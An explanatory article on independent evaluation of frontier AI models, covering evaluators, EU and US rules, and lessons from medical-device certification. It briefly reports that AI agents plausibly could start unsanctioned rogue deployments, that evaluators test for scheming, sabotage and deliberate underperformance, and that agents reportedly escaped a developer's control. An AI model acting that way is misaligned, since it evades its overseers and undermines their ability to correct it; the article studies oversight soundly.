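# Independent evaluation of the risks of general-purpose AI models

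## What an independent evaluation is and who does it

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. Examples include large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. General-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability available at a given time are called frontier models. An independent evaluation is an assessment of a general-purpose model, or of the company that develops it, by an outside body that the company does not control. The evaluator examines whether the model could foreseeably do serious harm and whether the developer's own account of the danger is accurate.

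A general-purpose AI model can write software, answer medical questions and keep lonely people company. Nobody can list and test for the ways it might hurt someone as thoroughly as an engineer can for a kettle, which has one job and nearly all of whose dangers are known. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests these models, gives several reasons. The models have too many uses to foresee. The same ability often serves good and bad ends, and whether harm follows depends partly on things outside the model, such as who is using it. Users can also draw new abilities out of a model after release with cleverer prompts, further training or extra software tools.

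Evaluators pick the risks that look most serious rather than working from a complete list. They work out how some ability of the model could lead to some harm in the world (the institute calls this risk modelling), then test for the abilities along that path. A reassuring result therefore covers only the paths that someone thought of.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In February 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, began an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) used inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission.

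METR first had to agree a process with each company, without an existing template. Each company gave METR access to its most capable in-house model, including the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR tested the models, combined the results with this information and published research, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their confidential information METR could publish. METR sent them a draft of the public report a week before publication, as notice and not for approval, and made small corrections. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not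 the means to make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

METR acknowledges that cooperating with the companies limited its reporting. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then left. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it needed good working relations with the companies.

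### What evaluators examine

Most outside work so far concerns a model's abilities. In this kind of model evaluation, evaluators give the model tasks and score the results. The AI Security Institute makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a target computer system and find a hidden marker. The score means little unless the evaluator has worked hard at elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. The AI Security Institute admits that it is still far from being able to claim that it gets the most a determined user could get from a model.

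Evaluators study what a model tends to do separately from what it can do, because a model that can write a convincing lie may rarely tell one unasked. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming. Scheming means covertly working against the developer to pursue goals nobody intended.

Evaluators also test safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to keep users from dangerous abilities. They do this by trying to get round them. For these tests they need the model with its protections on, as close as possible to what an attacker would meet, whereas to measure ability they would prefer a helpful-only model, a version with few or no trained refusals. A commissioner who asks for "a safety test" without saying whether it should measure ability or safeguards may get the wrong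 one.

An evaluator can also examine the developer's risk report, which is the company's written case that its model's risks are acceptable. The evaluator then mainly judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and the answer can be mixed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

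Finally, an evaluator may assess the company itself. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which no test of a single model can determine. Such work is new. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

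The same paper distinguishes between terms that people in the field often use loosely. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, while an evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or a company. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for rigorous verification and evaluation by outsiders with deep access to non-public information. They grade audits by assurance levels, which depend on how much the assessor took on trust. They said that frontier AI auditing, by this standard, did not yet exist.

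### What developers use outsiders for

Developers bring in outside evaluators for different reasons, and the reason affects how useful the results are to others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists three functions of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An evaluator may rerun the developer's tests, which is most useful when a model scored just below a danger threshold. The evaluator may also check whether a test measures the right thing. A quiz about pathogens, for example, may mostly measure knowledge of general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. In the broadest form of confirmation, the evaluator reviews all the reasoning from the test results to the decision to release the model.

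OpenAI chose confirmation for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and retrain. The company had retrained the model itself to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It judged that few outside bodies had the equipment to repeat this, so it asked outside reviewers to criticise its method instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the review took several weeks and that the company changed its final procedure in response. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a reviewer who only reads documents will miss errors in how the developer ran the tests, and that documents describe a safeguard as designed, which may differ from the safeguard in operation.

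The forum uses "robustness" to mean testing the same safety claims by independent methods. The evaluator uses its own tasks or attacks the safeguards as a criminal might. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of the model. Those working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested it with and without safeguards, and several others could read its chain of thought, where they might notice the model deliberately underperforming. A conclusion is more credible when teams reach it by different methods, but outside methods also vary in quality.

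Supplementation fills a gap in the developer's expertise. For example, OpenAI invited specialists to test a helpful-only model on biological scenarios they devised and to score how much its advice would help a novice. This work is valuable, but the Frontier Model Forum describes supplementation as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing tests for the developer or adding capacity at busy times. An outside expert's name in a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a model, therefore doesn't prove that anyone independent checked the developer's conclusions.

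### Who the evaluators are

Governments run some of the largest evaluation teams. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has considerably fewer resources. State bodies can draw on national security expertise about who might misuse a model and how, which no private evaluator can match.

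The specialist non-profits are small. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. Each tends to have its own subject. METR concentrates on what models can do autonomously, Apollo Research on deception, and SecureBio on biological risk. Transluce is known for white-box work, which examines a model's internal activity as well as its answers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models.

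Commercial firms are also entering the field. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5. In September 2026 Anthropic partnered with Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That is a large sum for a field that employed perhaps a few hundred people full-time, by Brundage and colleagues' January estimate.

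Academics and civil society groups mostly work with the access any customer has, so they can begin without a company's cooperation but have the least access of any evaluators. Two such organisations, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and Humane Intelligence, helped convene a workshop in October 2024 on the difficulties of this work. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that researchers who probe a model without the company's invitation may face legal liability, and that they have no settled procedure for reporting a flaw that affects several companies.

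### The case for outsiders, and the developers' reply

At that workshop Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Part of the problem is that a developer judging whether its model is too dangerous to release also stands to profit from the release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Even when a close-knit team acts in good faith, it can talk itself out of its doubts. Outsiders bring scepticism and skills the team lacks. The British and American institutes have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed.

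Independent evaluators are also useful even if the company is perfectly honest and competent. Much of the evidence about a model's risks would help attackers or competitors, so the company cannot publish it and the public cannot check it. An outside evaluator can read it in confidence and report whether the company's conclusions are reasonable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for granting them access.

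An evaluator who works with several companies can also compare them, notice that one has solved a problem another still has, and spread the better practice. The public has so far seen fewer such comparisons than it could have. In its exercise with four companies, METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them on capabilities or safety.

Developers rarely oppose outside evaluation outright, but they argue that it should be selective and should add to internal testing rather than replace it. They worry that each additional person who handles confidential material, or a model that does not refuse harmful requests, might leak it. They also point to the computing power and staff time that outside evaluation requires, and they say that the methods are immature. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do the work rigorously, and that the results of different evaluators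 are hard to compare without technical standards.

These difficulties are real, but they do not all support the conclusions developers would like to draw. The security concern affects which evaluators to admit and on what terms. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and with the specialists they hire to break into their networks. Staff time is a heavier burden when only some companies volunteer, because the careful ones take it on and the careless ones do not. Brundage and colleagues see this as a reason for wide participation. The developers' own tests rely on the same immature methods as independent evaluations. That objection is strongest against treating a good result as a certificate of safety, and evaluators agree with it on this point. The AI Security Institute considers the science too new for anyone to give confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

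### From 2023 to autumn 2026

METR dates the first entry in its list of evaluations, on GPT-4 and Claude, to March 2023. Britain began building its institute's testing team that November, and by 2024 the team was testing models before release. METR's list includes fourteen more reports between August 2024 and September 2026. Developers cooperated on eleven of them. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without their developers' involvement. In these years, outsiders often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before the public did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally.

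Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 frontier companies committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team such access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first group. The stays are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported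 that the pilot looked much more restrictive.

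## When an outside evaluation is required

No law in the European Union or the United States explicitly requires developers to have outsiders test a new model before release. The closest equivalent is a commitment, with two exemptions, in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will examine the company, not the model. Six American companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but the promise is not legally binding.

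| Rule | Binding on the developer? | What outsiders examine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Nothing necessarily, since the developer may do its own tests | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, if the Commission decides to evaluate | The model | August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary; applies to signatories | The model, for each systemic risk | July 2025 |
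| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Yes | The company's compliance and internal controls | January 2028 |
| California and New York laws | Yes | Nothing necessarily, but the developer must disclose how far it used outsiders | January 2026 and January 2027 |
| White House accord | No | The company's safety controls | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

### From the Parliament's text to the AI Act

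In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of what became the EU's AI Act. Article 28b of that version covered "foundation models", roughly what the final law calls general-purpose AI models. It would have required developers to show, before release, that they had identified and reduced the reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers would have had to use appropriate methods, "such as" involving independent experts.

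The words "such as" made outside experts an example of a good method rather than a requirement, so a developer with convincing in-house tests might have met the Parliament's requirements too. But Article 28b would have applied to foundation models of every size, and it listed a broad range of harms.

The Parliament then had to agree a text with national governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving foundation models to codes of conduct. The compromise reached that December put the heavier duties only on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

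Under Article 55, the developers of these models must evaluate them using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article no longer mentions independent experts. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but create no duties of their own, mentions "internal or independent external testing", which leaves the choice to the developer.

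Article 92 allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, to evaluate a model itself. It may do so when the developer's documents do not show whether the developer is complying, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Some of those experts may come from the scientific panel, a body of up to 60 specialists who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can also prompt an evaluation by formally alerting the AI Office to a risk.

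The Act leaves the detailed procedure, including how the Commission selects its experts, to implementing rules. Article 92 gives the Commission a power of inspection, so a developer cannot order an evaluation under it, and many models may never undergo one.

### The Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail of Article 55 to a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. A developer that signs the Code can use it to show that it meets its legal duties, while one that doesn't sign has to show this another way. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

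The commitment on outsiders is in Appendix 3.5 of the Code's chapter on safety and security. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, gives the wording. Signatories test the model themselves and also ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" do so. (The Code has its own conditions for who is qualified and what access they get.)

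This commitment applies separately to each systemic risk. The Code names four that every signatory must consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

A developer must add any other systemic risks it identifies. The Code gives many examples, including risks to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and democratic processes. Most of the risks on the Parliament's 2023 list therefore appear in the Code only as examples for developers to consider. Outsiders will examine a model for discrimination, for instance, only if the developer has first concluded that discrimination is a systemic risk of that model.

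Under the Code, developers carry out the full assessment, which includes outside evaluation, before placing a model on the market, and again if later events undermine the conclusion that its risks are acceptable. While a developer is still using a model only internally, the Code commits it to lighter tests, which need not involve outsiders. This leaves a gap in outside evaluation during internal use, the period Apollo Research is worried about.

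Outsiders' role narrowed during drafting. The first draft, published in November 2024, already included independent expert testing before release. The third, in March 2025, would have had outsiders assess systemic risk more generally, including through model evaluations. The final text requires outsiders only for model evaluations. The AI Office receives the developer's Model Report, the Code's name for a risk report, but no other outsider has to check how the developer got from its test results to the decision to release.

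Google and Meta complained publicly in early 2025 that drafts of the code went beyond the Act. The Act's wording gave them some support on outside testing, which Article 55 does not mention. The counter-argument is that a voluntary code may reasonably be more specific than the law it helps developers follow. Meta refused to sign the final version and repeated its complaint. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Appendix 3.5.

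Other critics thought the drafts were too weak. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the third draft made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final list of four named risks covers these only where manipulation is the means of harm.

In a statement published with the chapter, the experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had made "difficult trade-offs". They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. They also warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations may cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission changes it. In that case, many more developers would be looking for the same few evaluators.

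### The "similarly safe" exemption

A signatory needs no outside evaluation for a given risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The signatory applies this test itself and chooses the reference model, which must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The signatory must also know the reference model well, which the Code presumes for models the signatory developed itself, and have no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

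The new model then has to meet three conditions under Appendix 2 of the Code:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could lead to the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for general ability and for abilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
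3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

Where the evidence is uncertain, the developer must allow a wide enough safety margin.

Suppose a developer has sold a model called Larch since May 2025 and now wants to release Larch Lite, a smaller and cheaper version. The models and the scores below are invented, and each score has a margin of error of plus or minus two percentage points. The example concerns the risk of large-scale cyberattacks.

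| | Larch (reference) | Larch Lite | Larch Lite after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability benchmark | 66% | 62% | 65% |
| Cyberattack benchmark | 33% | 29% | 41% |
| How long it can work unattended | Minutes | Minutes | Days |
| Safeguards | Refusals and monitoring | The same | The same |

Larch can serve as the reference because the developer built it, it was on sale before July 2025, and nothing has happened to suggest that its cyber risk is unacceptable. Larch Lite scores four points lower on both benchmarks. Even if the errors were as unfavorable to the developer as possible, Larch Lite would only match Larch. It has the same safeguards and no new abilities, and an attacker could do nothing with it that they couldn't already do with Larch. The developer can therefore release Larch Lite without an outside evaluation of cyber risk.

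Before the launch, however, the developer trains Larch Lite further to carry out long software tasks without supervision. Its score on the cyberattack benchmark rises to 41%, well above Larch's 33% even after allowing for error, so the model fails the second condition. It also fails the first, because a criminal could now leave it probing a company's network for days, which was impossible with Larch. The developer must therefore look for an outside evaluator.

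Larch Lite would have failed even if the training had not changed its benchmark scores, because the ability to work unattended for days is a known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk. A developer that looked only at the scores would miss this difference.

The result for cyberattacks does not decide the result for other risks. If the further training left Larch Lite no better at biology, the developer might still claim the exemption for biological weapons, but it would first have to consider whether the model's ability to work unattended for long periods could help someone build one.

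The exemption has a sensible purpose, because developers often release smaller or cheaper versions of existing models and there are too few evaluators to spend weeks on each. But a model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider ever evaluated it. The new model's exemption then relies on a judgement that only the developer has made. The appendix also does not plainly rule out using an exempted model as the reference for the next one, so minor increases that a developer may disregard once could add up over several releases.

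The Code has a partial remedy for a reference model that proves unsafe. If Larch lost its status as a safe reference after criminals were found to be using it for serious attacks, the developer would have six months to find another reference for Larch Lite or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. It could keep selling Larch Lite in the meantime.

### When no evaluator can be found

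The second exemption applies when a developer searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The search must start early, and the Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must also promptly notify any evaluators it has identified. If it still appoints nobody, it may go ahead, but it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

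Because the specialist evaluators are so small, a developer could search in good faith and still not find one. A search could also fail because the developer offered poor terms or too little time, and Appendix 3.5 sets no minimum fee to help the AI Office distinguish the two cases. A developer that plans to rely on this exemption would benefit from recording whom it approached, when, and on what terms. The call alone takes about four weeks, so a company that opens it two weeks before launch has not made an early search.

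### Enforcement in the EU

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but for models already on sale by then, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. But enforcement against general-purpose models went ahead, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

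A signatory that skips an outside evaluation without a valid exemption does not automatically break the law, but it loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with Article 55 and can expect questions. If the Commission then finds a breach of the Act, it takes commitments made under the Code into account when it sets the fine. Refusing the Commission access for an Article 92 evaluation is a separate ground for a fine.

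The AI Office has started by formally requesting information from developers of general-purpose models. It sent the first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped its control, journalists asked a Commission spokesman what action the Act allowed. He replied that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), wrote that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

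It is doubtful whether the Commission can carry out many evaluations itself. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the unit responsible for them had 36 staff when the new powers began. A year earlier, the chairs who led the Code's drafting had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. For now, developers will probably arrange most outside evaluations in the EU themselves, under the Code.

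### State laws in the United States

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, under a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These companies must be audited every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

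The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with these requirements, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and only if the harm would come about in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert help with a weapon or evading control.

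None of this requires the auditor to test a model. If a company's framework requires a certain cyber test before each release, the auditor can check that the company ran the test and acted on the result, but does not have to decide whether the test was good or the company's danger threshold was sensible. A company that faithfully follows a lax framework could therefore get a clean report.

The law can still make an outside model evaluation compulsory indirectly. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and a company that doesn't follow its own framework violates the law. A developer whose framework says outsiders will test every new model for biological risk must therefore have those tests done, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

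The company must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Only the Illinois attorney general can sue over a violation, such as failing to have the audit done, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. By comparison, the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. A large developer may worry more about having to publish the report than about the Illinois penalty.

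California and New York do not require audits. Their laws generally require developers to "assess and disclose" how they handle risk, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their use of third-party assessors and to disclose with each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can lawfully report that none were involved. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027. In both states, a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to publish a required document or breaking a promise in its own framework.

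In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

### The White House accord and the federal bills

No federal law requires an outside evaluation. The nearest federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI), a two-page document that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The company sets up controls to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

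The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the administration and the six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed on some. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

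The accord also does not make clear what the auditors are to examine. In Mascellino's account, they assess whether the company's controls are working. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the White House's December statement refers to monitoring "model safety". An auditor could check a company's controls largely from records and interviews, but would have to test the model to say whether it is safe. Anyone drafting one of these contracts before the end of December will have to choose what the auditor examines.

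Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, writes in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could thus keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out, but the gap she describes is real. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" seems to cover both a research non-profit like METR and an accounting firm, and the two would do quite different work.

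The accord sets no penalty for a signatory that breaks its promise, though the company would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Some companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign. The accord states that its measures might one day become law.

Several members of Congress want to require outside evaluations sooner. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the AI policy publication Transformer described three proposals, none of which has become law. Each would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft,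 would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

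## How product certification works in other sectors

Some other products already need approval before release, which Senator Schiff's bill would introduce for advanced AI models. In the European Union, a company cannot sell an artificial heart valve until an outside body has certified it. In the United States, a company cannot sell an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the design. Both systems were in use for decades before the first frontier models were trained, and each has failed badly at least once, so both supporters and opponents of certifying AI cite them.

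### From legal requirement to recall

Conformity assessment is how a manufacturer shows that a product meets the EU's legal requirements before selling it. It applies to toys, lifts, machinery, medical devices and many other goods. The details vary by product, but the sequence is much the same. The usual handbook is the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022).

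1. The law states essential requirements in general terms. A toy, for example, must not endanger the child who plays with it.
2. European standards bodies write harmonised standards, which turn those requirements into measurements and test methods. Following them is voluntary, but the law presumes that a product built to a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers.
3. The manufacturer analyses the risks, tests the product and puts the evidence in a technical file.
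4. Someone checks the product and the file against the requirements. For most low-risk products the manufacturer does this alone. For riskier ones the law calls for a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to do the checking. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it.
5. The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible, and puts the CE mark on the product.
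6. National market surveillance authorities inspect products already on sale. They can demand the technical file and test samples.
7. If a product turns out to be dangerous, the authority can order the manufacturer to correct it, withdraw it from shops or recall it from customers.

On most goods, the CE mark is only the manufacturer's own declaration, though shoppers often think it means an authority has approved the product. The EU also has rules for those who assess products. BSI's *Updated guidance on implementation of EU product rules* lists standards for assessors' competence and a policy on accreditation (formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial) among the system's elements.

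### A breast implant's route to market

A company that develops a new silicone breast implant must first determine the device's risk class under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Breast implants are in class III, the highest, so the company cannot simply declare that its product complies. It has to show, for instance, that the shell resists rupture and that the gel does not harm the surrounding tissue, and it will usually also need a clinical study.

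The company then applies to a notified body whose designation covers implants. It cannot apply to two at once, which prevents it from comparing them and choosing the more lenient. It may have to wait, because notified bodies for medical devices are in short supply. The notified body audits the quality management system, meaning the company's procedures for designing, making and checking its products. It also examines the technical file and the clinical evidence. For many class III implants, a panel of independent experts then reviews the notified body's assessment of that evidence. If the notified body is satisfied that the requirements are met, it issues its certificates, and the company signs the declaration and prints the CE mark with the notified body's four-digit number beside it.

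As adopted in 2017, the regulation requires the notified body to keep auditing the company after the launch, at least once a year. At least once every five years, the notified body must also visit unannounced and test samples. The company must report serious incidents to the national authority. The notified body can suspend or withdraw its certificate, and the authority can order a recall.

### The PIP implants

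The EU strengthened these checks partly because of a French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Its implants carried the CE mark, but PIP had filled them with cheap industrial-grade silicone that nobody had cleared for human use. Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling* reports that PIP made them between 2001 and 2010 and that up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received them.

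PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. According to the National Law Review, the rules of the time required it to audit PIP's quality system, examine the implant's design and carry out surveillance after sale. But PIP was making a different implant from the one described in its design file. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Brick Court Chambers reports that she argued that inspecting PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that it was not using an approved silicone.

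TÜV Rheinland replied that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union largely accepted that reading of the old rules. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records, but had to act when evidence suggested that a device might not comply.

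French courts disagreed on whether TÜV Rheinland was liable over PIP's faulty breast implants. An appeals court overturned a 2013 ruling against the company, so hundreds of women would have to repay their damages (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). In 2021 a Paris appeals court ruled in favour of 2,700 women (Cyprus Mail, 2021). Two years later another appeals court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 each (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). France's highest criminal court had meanwhile recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud (Citeline, *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*).

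A notified body can be at fault even when a manufacturer has deceived it. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a law firm's comment on one of the rulings against TÜV, warns that a manufacturer's fraud may be no defence if a thorough inspection could have uncovered it. After the PIP scandal, the European Commission issued guidance on unannounced audits and acknowledged that there was no established practice for them. The case heavily influenced the revised device law, according to Mezher (2017) in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*.

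AI evaluators face a similar problem. If they can only send questions to a model over the internet, they have to take the developer's word that customers will get the same model.

### High-risk AI systems under Article 43

The EU's AI Act applies conformity assessment to "high-risk" AI systems, mostly those built for sensitive uses such as hiring, border control or running a power grid. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Once these postponed rules apply, the process will involve harmonised standards, a technical file, a declaration and a CE mark.

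Article 43 of the Act determines who checks a system. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires only "internal control", with no notified body, for seven of the eight sensitive areas the Act lists, including education, employment, credit, policing and the courts. The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. A provider in this area that has applied the harmonised standards may choose between internal control and a notified body, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*. A provider that has not applied them in full must use a notified body. AI inside a product that already needs outside certification, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual procedure.

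Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical file with the law's requirements and confirms that its design process matches the file. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* gives the full list. A notified body, where one is involved, examines the quality system and the technical file and then monitors the quality system, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*.

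A company can therefore sell CE-marked software for sorting job applications even if no outsider has examined it. One of the Act's recitals justifies limiting outside assessment in this way because professional certifiers have little experience with AI so far, and describes the limit as suitable for an initial phase. Most ordinary products in the EU also go on sale based on the manufacturer's own declaration that they meet the rules.

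Under the EU AI Act, general-purpose models need no conformity assessment and get no CE mark, and notified bodies have no role in checking them. If a company builds its job-application software on Claude or GPT, only the software goes through the conformity assessment in Article 43. The model's developer has only the duties for general-purpose models, such as those in Article 55, and the commitments in the Code of Practice if it has signed.

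### Aircraft, where the manufacturer checks for the authority

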